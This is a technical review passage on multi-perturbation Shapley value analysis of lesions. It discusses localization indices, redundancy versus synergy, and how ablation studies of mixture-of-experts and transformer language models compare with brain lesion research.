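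Lesions in newer models also support some specialization. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identified small sets of experts that seemed to hold particular facts, then lowered their routing scores so that the router would choose others. GLM-4.5-Air then failed 44 to 50 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 4 to 8 per cent after the same treatment of random sets of equal size. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 33 to 38 per cent and 3 to 6 per cent. The Mixtral study has no such comparison with random sets. However, this experiment tested individual facts, and an expert that matters for one fact about geography may not specialize in geography.

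A lesion in one layer can also change which experts the router chooses in the next. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) found in two models that the effect of replacing an expert depends on both the expert's own output and these later choices. An early expert in Mixtral may therefore receive credit for every task partly because losing it sends tokens to the wrong experts afterwards. MSA combines these direct and indirect effects in the expert's contribution and doesn't separate them.

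### What an expert does, and how

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that MSA takes a lot of computation and that it shows what a unit contributes but not how. It was Su and colleagues who explained how Mixtral's top expert works, by tracing its output through the later layers. Dixit and colleagues don't report interactions between experts, so their study doesn't show which experts can compensate for each other.

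*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes what each expert responds to instead of measuring its contribution. For each expert, it finds the 20 texts in which the expert's output, multiplied by its routing weight, is largest. A language model then writes a label for what the texts have in common, and another uses the label to distinguish ten texts that activate the expert from ten that don't. A label can describe what an expert responds to, but an expert may respond to something without affecting the model's answers. Using labels and contributions together would be more informative, since a label could suggest why an expert contributes to one subtask and not another.

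The amount of computation is a growing problem because newer models have many more experts. With the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1,000 orders would need 24 times as many evaluations as Mixtral did. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) avoids lesions. It records which combinations of experts the router chooses and uses the frequency of each combination as its payoff in a coalitional game. The model keeps competitive accuracy after losing 20 or 40 per cent of its experts. Zhang says that the scores aren't exact Shapley values. They also don't measure what lesions measure, because a frequently chosen combination has a high payoff even if the model would give the same answers without it.

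*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) stays closer to MSA. It divides a network's output among the paths that signals take through it. In its example, a network with inputs *a* and *b* has the output *a* + *b* − *ab*. Each input has one direct path and another through the product. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and the table shows how three methods divide it.

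| Path | Lesion this path only | Keep this path only | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b*, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, through the product | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| *b*, through the product | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The path method gives the same answer as the Shapley value here, with much less computation. The two agree whenever the output is a sum of products in which each path's input appears at most once. Real language models don't have this form, so the path method can differ from MSA in them. A useful next step would be to run both methods on a model small enough for MSA and compare their rankings.

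## Can it tell whether a function is localized or distributed?

MSA gives one contribution per element. A function looks localized if one element contributes nearly everything, and distributed if all the elements contribute about equally. Most real results fall between these extremes, so researchers have proposed indices that reduce the list of contributions to a single number.

### The indices

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues proposed the first index in 2000, together with the Performance Prediction Algorithm. They call a task completely distributed when every element contributes equally, a state they name full equipotentiality after Lashley. Localization is the distance from that state:

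*L* = sd(*c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>) / √((*n* − 1)/*n*²),

where sd is the standard deviation and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the contribution of element *i*, scaled so that the absolute values add up to 1. The denominator is the largest standard deviation possible, which occurs when one element has all the credit. *L* therefore runs from 0 (equal contributions) to 1 (a single contributor). For a network with several tasks, they average *L* over the tasks.

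A matching index measures how specialized one element is across *P* tasks:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = sd(|*c*<sub>*i*1</sub>|, …, |*c*<sub>*iP*</sub>|) / √((*P* − 1)/*P*²).

An element's specialization should be 0 if it contributes equally to every task and 1 if it serves only one. The formula in a draft of the paper by Aharonov-Barki and colleagues doesn't quite do this, because it uses contributions that add up to 1 across the elements for each task, rather than across the tasks for each element. An element that contributes 0.2 to one of two tasks and nothing to the other has a specialization of 0.2, the same as an element that contributes 0.6 to one and 0.4 to the other. Scaling each element's contributions to add up to 1 first would solve the problem, giving 1 for the first element and 0.2 for the second.

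The index of distributed computation, which Dixit and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a single contributor to 1 for equal contributions. It squares each contribution, divides by the sum of the squares to get a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and calculates the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

*D* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / ln *n*, with *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *c*<sub>*i*</sub>² / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*<sub>*j*</sub>².

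Dividing by ln *n*, the largest possible entropy, keeps *D* between 0 and 1.

Suppose four elements contribute 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is 0.26 and the largest possible is 0.43, so *L* is 0.26/0.43, or 0.60. For *D*, the squared contributions are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which give shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The entropy of these shares is 0.28, and dividing it by ln 4, or 1.39, gives a *D* of about 0.20.

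| Contributions | Localization *L* | Distribution *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squaring the contributions pushes *D* towards "localized". The first element in the example contributes seven times as much as each of the others, but its square is 49 times as large, so its share rises from 70 to 94 per cent. With absolute values instead of squares, the same formula would give 0.68, and the function would look mostly distributed. Absolute values would also provide the non-negative shares that entropy needs, without exaggerating the differences.

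The two indices also treat negative contributions differently. *D* ignores the sign, so an element that does harm counts as much as one that helps by the same amount. *L* keeps the sign, so a negative contribution lies further from the average and raises the score. The two opponents from the first section contribute 1/2 and −1/2, which makes both *L* and *D* equal to 1. An *L* of 1 means that a single element does everything, while a *D* of 1 means that the two share the function equally. Any study with negative contributions, such as the cat studies, should therefore state which index it uses and how it treats the signs.

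### Evolved agents

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues calculated *L* for the three evolved agents described in the first section. The agent with a position sensor scored 0.56, and the two that relied on feedback from their motor neurons scored 0.35 and 0.47. This order makes sense, because the motor neurons contribute almost nothing in the agent with the sensor, so most of the credit goes to the command neuron and a few others.

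The scores are easier to interpret as a number of equal contributors. If no contribution is negative, a score of 0.56 in a ten-neuron network means that credit is spread about as widely as it would be among two or three equal neurons. A score of 0.35 in a network of that size corresponds to between four and five equal neurons. The third network had about twice as many neurons, and its score of 0.47 corresponds to about four equal neurons. Even the most distributed of the three agents was therefore far from equipotentiality.

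Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report that the scores agree well with their earlier findings about these networks. Those findings were qualitative, so they can support the order of the scores but not their exact size. The contributions also came from the Performance Prediction Algorithm, not from Shapley values. As the first section showed, that algorithm can fit the same pair of backups with contributions of 0.5 and 0.5, which give an *L* of 0, or 0.9 and 0.1, which give an *L* of 0.8.

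### Digit classifiers

Dixit and colleagues used small networks that recognize handwritten digits to test what makes a function more or less distributed. The networks had up to 200 hidden neurons, and the researchers trained ten for each setting, which reduces the risk of mistaking an accident of one training run for a general pattern. Some of the networks trained with a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error that training tries to minimize, and an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. (These names have nothing to do with the localization index *L*.)

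Both penalties concentrated the contributions in a few hub neurons, each of which contributed to several digits. The penalized networks were therefore more localized but not more specialized. This is a good reason to keep the two indices separate, since people often take "localized" to mean that each part has its own job.

To check the contributions, Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 highest-ranked neurons from networks of 200 neurons. Accuracy fell to chance (about 10 per cent) in the penalized networks, but only to 50 per cent in the others. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou had found a similar concentration in Inception-v3, a much larger image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values effectively destroyed its accuracy.

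The networks needed more neurons for some digits than for others. They used more for a 9 than for a 1, perhaps because a 1 is often a single stroke. Digits that look alike tended to share neurons. In small networks without a penalty, the size of a neuron's weights was a poor guide to its contribution, probably because nothing in their training discourages large weights that cancel one another out. This matters to engineers who shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights.

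*D* also fell as the networks grew. This suggests that larger networks compute in a more localized way, though some of the fall could come from the formula. Suppose 20 neurons share a task equally and all the others are idle.

| Hidden neurons | Working neurons | *L* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The same 20 neurons make the same contributions in every row, but *D* falls because ln *n* grows. Reporting *n*<sup>*D*</sup>, the number of equal contributors that would produce the same entropy, would be clearer because it is 20 in all three rows. The two indices also aren't interchangeable in large networks. In the last row, *L* is close to the distributed end of its scale although nine tenths of the neurons contribute nothing.

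### Equal contributions from opposite systems

An index showing perfectly even contributions doesn't imply that the function emerges from many elements working together. The second section showed that two backups have the same contributions as two partners, and the same is true of larger systems. In every system in the next table, each element contributes 1/4, so *L* is 0 and *D* is 1.

| System of four elements | Score after 1 lesion | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Interaction of each pair |
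|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Any two are enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each adds a quarter | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| All four are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |

In the first system, each element can perform the whole function alone, so one could reasonably say that the function is localized in each of the four. In the last, no element can do anything without the other three. Lashley mainly meant that the surviving parts of an area could take over from the damaged ones. This is true of the first system but not the last, yet both score as fully equipotential.

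This ambiguity affects every system that MSA can analyse, including those with unequal contributions. Game theorists define the *dual* of a game as

*d*(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N*∖*S*),

where *N*∖*S* is the set of elements outside *S*. In a lesion experiment, *d*(*S*) is what the system loses when only the elements in *S* have lesions. It measures what a group is necessary for, while *v*(*S*) measures what the group is sufficient for. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. The reason is that adding elements in one order under *d* produces the same changes as adding them in the reverse order under *v*, and the Shapley value averages over both orders.

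Abe (2026) proves in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* that the game in which any one member of a group is enough is the dual of the game in which all of them are necessary. Economists who study voting like a measure that gives a game and its dual the same values, because a voter's power is then the same whether they count the proposals a coalition can pass or those it can block. But someone studying how a brain is organized wants to know whether any one region is enough for a function or all of them are necessary, and such a measure can't distinguish the two cases.

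Interactions can distinguish a system from its dual. An interaction compares what one element contributes when another is intact with what it contributes when the other is lesioned. Taking the dual swaps these two conditions, so every interaction keeps its size but changes sign, as in the first and last rows of the table. Keinan and colleagues included interactions in MSA from the start, but studies often report only contributions. Dixit and colleagues reported only contributions, and they acknowledge that contributions alone cannot reveal redundancy. Their networks without a penalty may have kept half their accuracy because other neurons backed up the lost ones, or because the lost neurons had only ever accounted for part of the accuracy.

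A simpler measure can miss an interaction. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the interaction of two players as the difference between *v*({*i*, *j*}) and *v*({*i*}) + *v*({*j*}), which takes only three measurements. When all four elements are necessary, this difference is zero, because neither one element nor two can perform the function alone. MSA avoids this problem by averaging the interaction over the states of the other elements.

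However, the two middle rows of the table have zero interactions even though one system can lose any two elements without harm and the other gets worse with every loss. Their *removal curves*, the scores after successive lesions, distinguish them.

### The choice of parts

How finely an investigator divides a system also affects the answer. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets for training data, where suppliers could earn more by posing as several people. Suppose two suppliers are both indispensable, so each receives 1/2 of the payment. If one of them splits its data between two false names, and all three parts are necessary, each name receives 1/3, so that supplier's total rises to 2/3 although it has supplied nothing new.

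A brain atlas can have the same effect unintentionally. If two regions are indispensable, each contributes 50 per cent. If the atlas then divides one of them into nine areas, all necessary, that region's total contribution rises to 90 per cent. Choosing a different average doesn't reliably solve the problem. Under the Banzhaf value, the supplier's total stays at 1/2 after a split into two parts but falls to 3/8 after a split into three.

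The indices can also change when the same brain is divided differently. Suppose regions A and B back each other up, and A works only if both its halves are intact. With A and B as the two elements, the contributions are equal, so *L* is 0 and *D* is 1, and the function looks fully distributed. If A is divided into its halves, B contributes 4/6 and each half of A contributes 1/6. *L* is then 0.50 and *D* is 0.39, so the function looks fairly localized. Dividing tissue that contributes nothing also makes a function look more localized, because it adds idle elements, as in the larger digit networks.

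There may be no correct level of detail for dividing a system into parts. *The Shapley group value* (2014) treats a group of players as one player and points out that each such merger creates a different game. An index therefore depends on the list of parts as well as the function. Comparing two indices is safest when both use the same list, as when one network performs two tasks or two networks have the same architecture but different training. The comparison of penalized and unpenalized digit networks of equal size meets this condition, but the comparison of small and large networks doesn't.

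### The choice of score

A single network can look localized on one task and distributed on another. In the worms, for example, contributions were spread more evenly for serotonin than for cAMP. Tasks differ, so this variation isn't a defect in the index. The problem is that an investigator can also change the answer by combining tasks or by converting a graded score to pass or fail.

Suppose a digit classifier has ten neurons, each of which recognizes one digit and contributes to no other. For each digit, *L* is 1 and *D* is 0. If the network is instead scored by its average accuracy over all ten digits, additivity means that each neuron contributes a tenth of the total, so *L* is 0 and *D* is 1. The function seems completely distributed because the score combines ten localized functions. Computing the index for each task and then averaging, as Aharonov-Barki and colleagues do, avoids this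 error. The specialization index would also reveal it, since every neuron would score 1. Dixit and colleagues likewise had to score the domains separately to see that the later experts in Mixtral specialize.

A pass mark can be just as misleading. If four elements add 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to performance, regardless of which others are intact, then *L* is 0.60 and *D* is 0.20 on the graded score.

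| How performance is scored | Contributions | *L* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Pass at 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass at 0.95 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the first element alone decides the result, but at 0.95 the system passes only if all four elements are intact, so they share the credit equally. The same function can therefore look localized or distributed depending on the pass mark, even though the four elements do the same things in both cases. The risk is greatest where researchers must choose a cut-off, as when they classify a stroke patient's movement as normal or impaired.

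### What to report with the index

An index is much more informative with a removal curve beside it. With estimated MSA, the curve for random removal requires no extra measurements, because it is the average of the recorded scores over the sampled orders.

The same curve also gives the average interaction over all pairs, which is the average drop from the first removal minus the average drop from the last, divided by *n* − 1. In the system where any one of four elements is enough, the first removal doesn't lower performance and the last lowers it by 1, which gives (0 − 1)/3 = −1/3, as in the table. A negative result means that redundancy outweighs synergy overall. But synergy between some pairs can cancel redundancy between others, and the formula uses only the two ends of the curve, so the middle needs checking too.

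When contributions are unequal, a second curve should show the effect of removing the highest-ranked elements first. A steep fall is evidence of localization only if random removal does much less harm. If every part is indispensable, removing any one of them destroys the function, whatever its rank. In the digit networks, the harm from losing the top 40 neurons would be weaker evidence of localization if losing any 40 had the same effect. A third curve, with the lowest-ranked elements removed first, shows whether the top ones can perform the function by themselves.

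A flat curve is also ambiguous, because performance holds up whether the lost elements had backups or never did anything. Ay and Krakauer (2007) similarly define robustness by both a system's dependence on its nodes and the causal contribution of those nodes, because otherwise an inert system would count as robust. Here the contributions distinguish the two cases, since a backup has a positive contribution and an idle element has none.

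An investigator still has to measure individual interactions to find out which elements back each other up. A network of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, but the 40 highest-ranked neurons form only 780. Measuring those 780 pairs first would show whether a concentrated function depends on neurons that work together or on neurons that can replace one another, though it would miss any backup among the neurons left out.

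## What carries over between brain research and AI interpretability?

People who study language models also learn by damaging them. They *ablate* (lesion) a component, or *patch* it by replacing its activity with the activity it had on a different input. Their reasoning is the same as in lesion studies of the brain, but the conditions differ.

| | Animals and yeast | Stroke patients | Artificial networks |
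|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the lesions | The experimenter | Nobody; they follow the blood vessels | The experimenter |
| Configurations measured | 31 of 256 in worms, 21 of 32 in yeast | At most one per patient | About 70,000 in the Space Invaders network |
| Adaptation afterwards | Possible, unless the lesion is brief | Months of recovery | None while the weights stay fixed |
| What takes the part's place | Cold or dead tissue, or a missing gene | Dead tissue | A value the experimenter chooses, usually zero |
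| Number of elements | 4 to 8 | 5 to 151 | 5 to 1,987 |
| Performance | One score per task | A bedside scale or test | One score, or every number in the output |

The first two rows favour artificial networks, but the third needs a qualification. A network with fixed weights can't relearn after a lesion, but the lesion immediately changes the inputs and activity of every later component. This alone can produce compensation, so the brain researchers' warning about single lesions also applies to language models.

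### Compensation after ablation

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total. The model converts the final total into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

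In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the answer, "Mary". The researchers removed those three and found that other heads took over, an effect they called backup behaviour.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output added directly to the logit of the chosen token, and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. Ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so the logit should fall by at least the direct contribution. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. When they ablated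 attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 increased its contribution and offset part of the drop. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and could have produced such backups.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the evidence to ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found compensation for the loss of single heads in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

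In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more precisely in the same GPT-2 small heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven single lesions added together. Single ablation was also a poor way to find the backups. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

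Backups account for only part of this compensation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured its sources on the same kind of sentence. Some heads normally lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to choose, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name. The rest of the network made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from increased contributions by other components, and 0.14 from the final step that rescales the running total. The cats with neglect show a similar release from inhibition, but in them it worsens the deficit.

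Gupta and colleagues also found that compensation shrinks as models grow. They compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data, after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters fully compensated for the loss, while the one with 12 billion still lost 0.38 logits. If this holds for other tasks, single lesions are less misleading in large models than in the small ones researchers most often analyze. But the result concerns one task, and 12 billion parameters is small for a current model.

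Two other studies suggest that compensation has limits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the entire circuit that a search had found for a task, then repeated the search on what was left. It found no strong, compact backup circuit in any of the four models, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compared removing a group of heads with removing them one at a time in models that answer questions about pictures. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed, 85.5 per cent did not change under any single removal in Qwen-VL 7B, compared with only 35.3 per cent in PaliGemma 3B.

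Those percentages probably exaggerate what single lesions miss, because they count only whether the answer changed. Removing each head on its own still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so a graded score would have shown that each head mattered without any combined lesions.

Some apparent responses to damage also occur in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to partly reverse the previous layer's output. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. This pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, however, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

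Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. They describe the compensating components as *counterweights*, which always oppose the ablated part but oppose it less when its signal weakens. They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights.

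### What averaging over many lesions adds

Ablating only the main part of a system can give the same result whether the system has a backup or a counterweight. In both systems below, the main part directly adds 10 points to the score.

| System | Both intact | Main part removed | Second part removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

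Removing the main part lowers the score by 7 points in each case, so the system seems to have repaired 3. MSA gives the main part a contribution of 8.5 in both systems, and the interaction is −3 in both. The second part's contribution differs. It is +1.5 for the backup, which can do some of the main part's work, and −1.5 for the counterweight, which only lowers the score.

Removing the second part alone would also have distinguished these systems, because the score rises in one and stays the same in the other. MSA has a clearer advantage when nobody knows which parts to remove together. A random order of removal places a given backup head in GPT-2 small after all three main heads a quarter of the time, so its role may show up even if the investigator doesn't know about those heads.

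Shapley value analysis takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 orders, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small require 144,000 removals, and the model must process all the test sentences after each one. Gong and colleagues' method needs 284 evaluations. It measures each head's effect in the intact model and again with the three main heads removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grew. It ranks a backup head above a head that isn't a backup 94 per cent of the time.

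That figure comes from a favourable test, since the researchers who first identified the backups also found them by removing the main heads. On other mechanisms, the method's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers also need to know the main heads before they can use the method. They could use whichever method takes less compute to choose candidates and then run MSA on those. Eleven heads have 2,048 configurations, few enough to measure them all, and the rest of the model would stay intact.

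Averaging also helps when several sets of parts can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that searching for a task's circuit with different inputs could return circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. A researcher who saw only one of them might think the task needed those particular heads. MSA avoids this mistake because it gives interchangeable heads equal credit.

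### The missing "absent" state

A stroke can remove part of a brain, but a unit in a network always has some value, so researchers who want to remove its contribution must choose a replacement value. They use zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on another input, which they call resampling.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them, so zero lies beyond the value for "false". Zeroing the neuron on a true statement therefore signals "false" more strongly than a real false statement would, and zeroing it on a false statement strengthens the correct signal.

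Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose,

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ,

where *v* is the value the researcher imposes and *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the statement and on its opposite. Δ is the value on the opposite statement minus the value on the statement itself. Leaving the neuron alone gives a dose of 1, the neutral value gives 0, and the value for the opposite statement gives −1. In the example, zeroing gives −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one, so the same lesion has opposite effects on the signal.

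The choice of how to remove a part affects every *v*(*S*) in MSA. Shapley's axioms determine how to average the measurements but not how to remove the part. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* lists 15 Shapley-based methods for explaining models. Some differ only in how they remove an input, for example by retraining the model without it or by averaging over its possible values. These methods can all satisfy the axioms and still give different contributions.

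MSA makes the problem worse by removing many units together. Later layers then receive totals unlike any that occurred in training, which adds to the objection that many of its measurements come from a broken model. Resampling keeps each unit within its normal range, but it is noisy and can combine values that never occur together. McGrath and colleagues averaged each ablation over 15 substitute prompts, and the effect varied a great deal between prompts.

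One option is to remove elements that can be absent during normal operation. In a mixture-of-experts model, most experts contribute nothing to any given token, so removing an expert and letting the router choose another leaves the model in a fairly normal state. Another option is to remove only the information in a unit's activity. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest injecting noise, which resembles the randomized firing that Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used. Neither option settles which removal is correct, but investigators could run the analysis with two kinds of removal and trust only the results that appear in both.

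Even when a removal works well, another feature may take the place of the one removed. When Dixit and colleagues removed the filters for brown hair from their face generator, the faces became blond, and when they removed the filters for blond hair, the faces became brunette. The contribution of the brown-hair filters is therefore measured against blond hair rather than hair of no colour.

### Are neurons the right parts?

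A network can also spread one feature over many neurons and use each neuron for several features. Suppose one feature raises the activity of two neurons equally, while another raises the first and lowers the second. Later layers can recover the first feature from the sum of the two activities and the second from the difference. Zeroing either neuron removes half of each signal, so MSA assigns both neurons equal contributions to both features, and the functions look distributed and unspecialized.

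If the elements are instead the sum and the difference, each feature has a single contributor and looks completely localized. MSA can be applied to either set of elements, but it doesn't show which set to use. The same problem arises in the brain, where the borders in an atlas may not match the borders of the areas that perform a function.

Single neurons are sometimes a reasonable choice of element. Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron in a Llama model, and two in each of three other models, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. Elements that follow features more closely also have drawbacks. Patrawala and colleagues warn that a feature found in one layer's output may be gone after the next layer, so it matters where in the network an investigator lesions it.

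### Choosing where to look

Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that an element's contribution doesn't explain how it works, but they describe MSA as a first step that shows which elements deserve closer study. In the game-playing network, MSA pointed them to a connection that had seemed unimportant in the single lesions, and this led them to find how the network suppresses its "no action" neuron.

In the Mixtral study, removing a single high-ranking expert harmed performance on school maths problems about as much as removing the 70 lowest-ranked. This is weaker support because Su and colleagues found and explained what appears to be the top expert without MSA, by looking for unusually large outputs.

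The study's results by layer may be a better use of MSA. Arithmetic depended heavily on the middle layers, while recalling capital cities depended mainly on the first and last. Researchers can use this pattern to choose which layers to examine for each task, and a search for large outputs wouldn't have shown it. But the study doesn't check whether ablating whole layers, which would take 32 lesions instead of thousands, would have given the same pattern.

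### From networks to brains

Brain researchers could use small artificial networks to test the weakest step in the stroke studies, the prediction of missing configurations:

1. Measure all the configurations of a small network and calculate the exact contributions.
2. Hide most of the measurements. Keep only a few hundred in which neighbouring elements tend to fail together, as brain regions do in a stroke.
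3. Train a predictor on the remaining measurements, run predicted MSA, and compare its contributions with the exact ones.

The deficits simulated in 2024 had only one or two causes. A trained network would be a harder test because it would have many contributors and interactions that nobody designed.

Language models compensate for damage without changing their weights, so a brain might also compensate immediately, before it relearns or rewires anything. A patient who performs well on the first day after a stroke may therefore still have lost something important. This is only a possibility, because a transformer is not a model of the cortex. The Pythia results also suggest that the amount of compensation can depend on a network's size, so a network of 19 neurons may be a poor guide to how much a brain compensates.

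A more direct approach is to make virtual lesions in a simulation of the biological system itself. Keinan and colleagues did this with the lamprey's swimming circuit, and Deutscher and colleagues with yeast metabolism. For a whole brain, researchers can use scans of the fibre tracts to estimate how strongly each pair of regions is connected, then simulate the activity that spreads along those connections.

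msapy can already run a separate MSA for each target region, which would then show how much every region influences every other. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest scoring how much information the target's activity still shares with its normal activity when other regions have lesions. With 1,000 removal orders per target, a simulated brain of 100 regions would need 9.9 million removals. That would take a little over a day of computing if each run took a hundredth of a second.

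A stroke might do the most harm in the regions with the most influence over the others, and researchers could check that prediction against patients. It could fail even if the simulation were good. Scans of fibre tracts don't show which way signals travel, and a simulation with fixed connections leaves out recovery. Such a simulation also doesn't produce speech or movement, so it can show a region's influence over other regions' activity but not its contribution to those abilities.

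### Who uses the method?

MSA has spread less than the idea behind it. The group around Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin, which devised the method, did the studies of evolved agents, and the Hamburg group did those of the game-playing network, the digit classifiers, Mixtral and the face generator. The Hamburg group has gained some outside collaborators, including Konrad Kording, whose microprocessor experiment helped motivate the 2022 study and who co-authored the 2025 one.

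The public record of the msapy software also suggests a small community. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 18 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) and one other package that depends on it. Fakhar and Dixit made all 98 code changes counted up to 2023. These figures leave out anyone who programs the method from scratch, which takes only a few dozen lines, so the community may be larger than they suggest.

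Similar methods have appeared under other names. The 15 methods listed above include Shapley net effects, which Lipovetsky and Conklin published in 2001, three years before MSA. Gong and colleagues cite Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* for the idea of averaging over coalitions, and they cite no paper on MSA.

Language-model researchers have nevertheless also seen a need for studies with multiple ablations. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether a compensating layer only restores the logit or also replaces the features that the ablated layer would have passed on, and they wrote that finding out would take more detailed studies of this kind.
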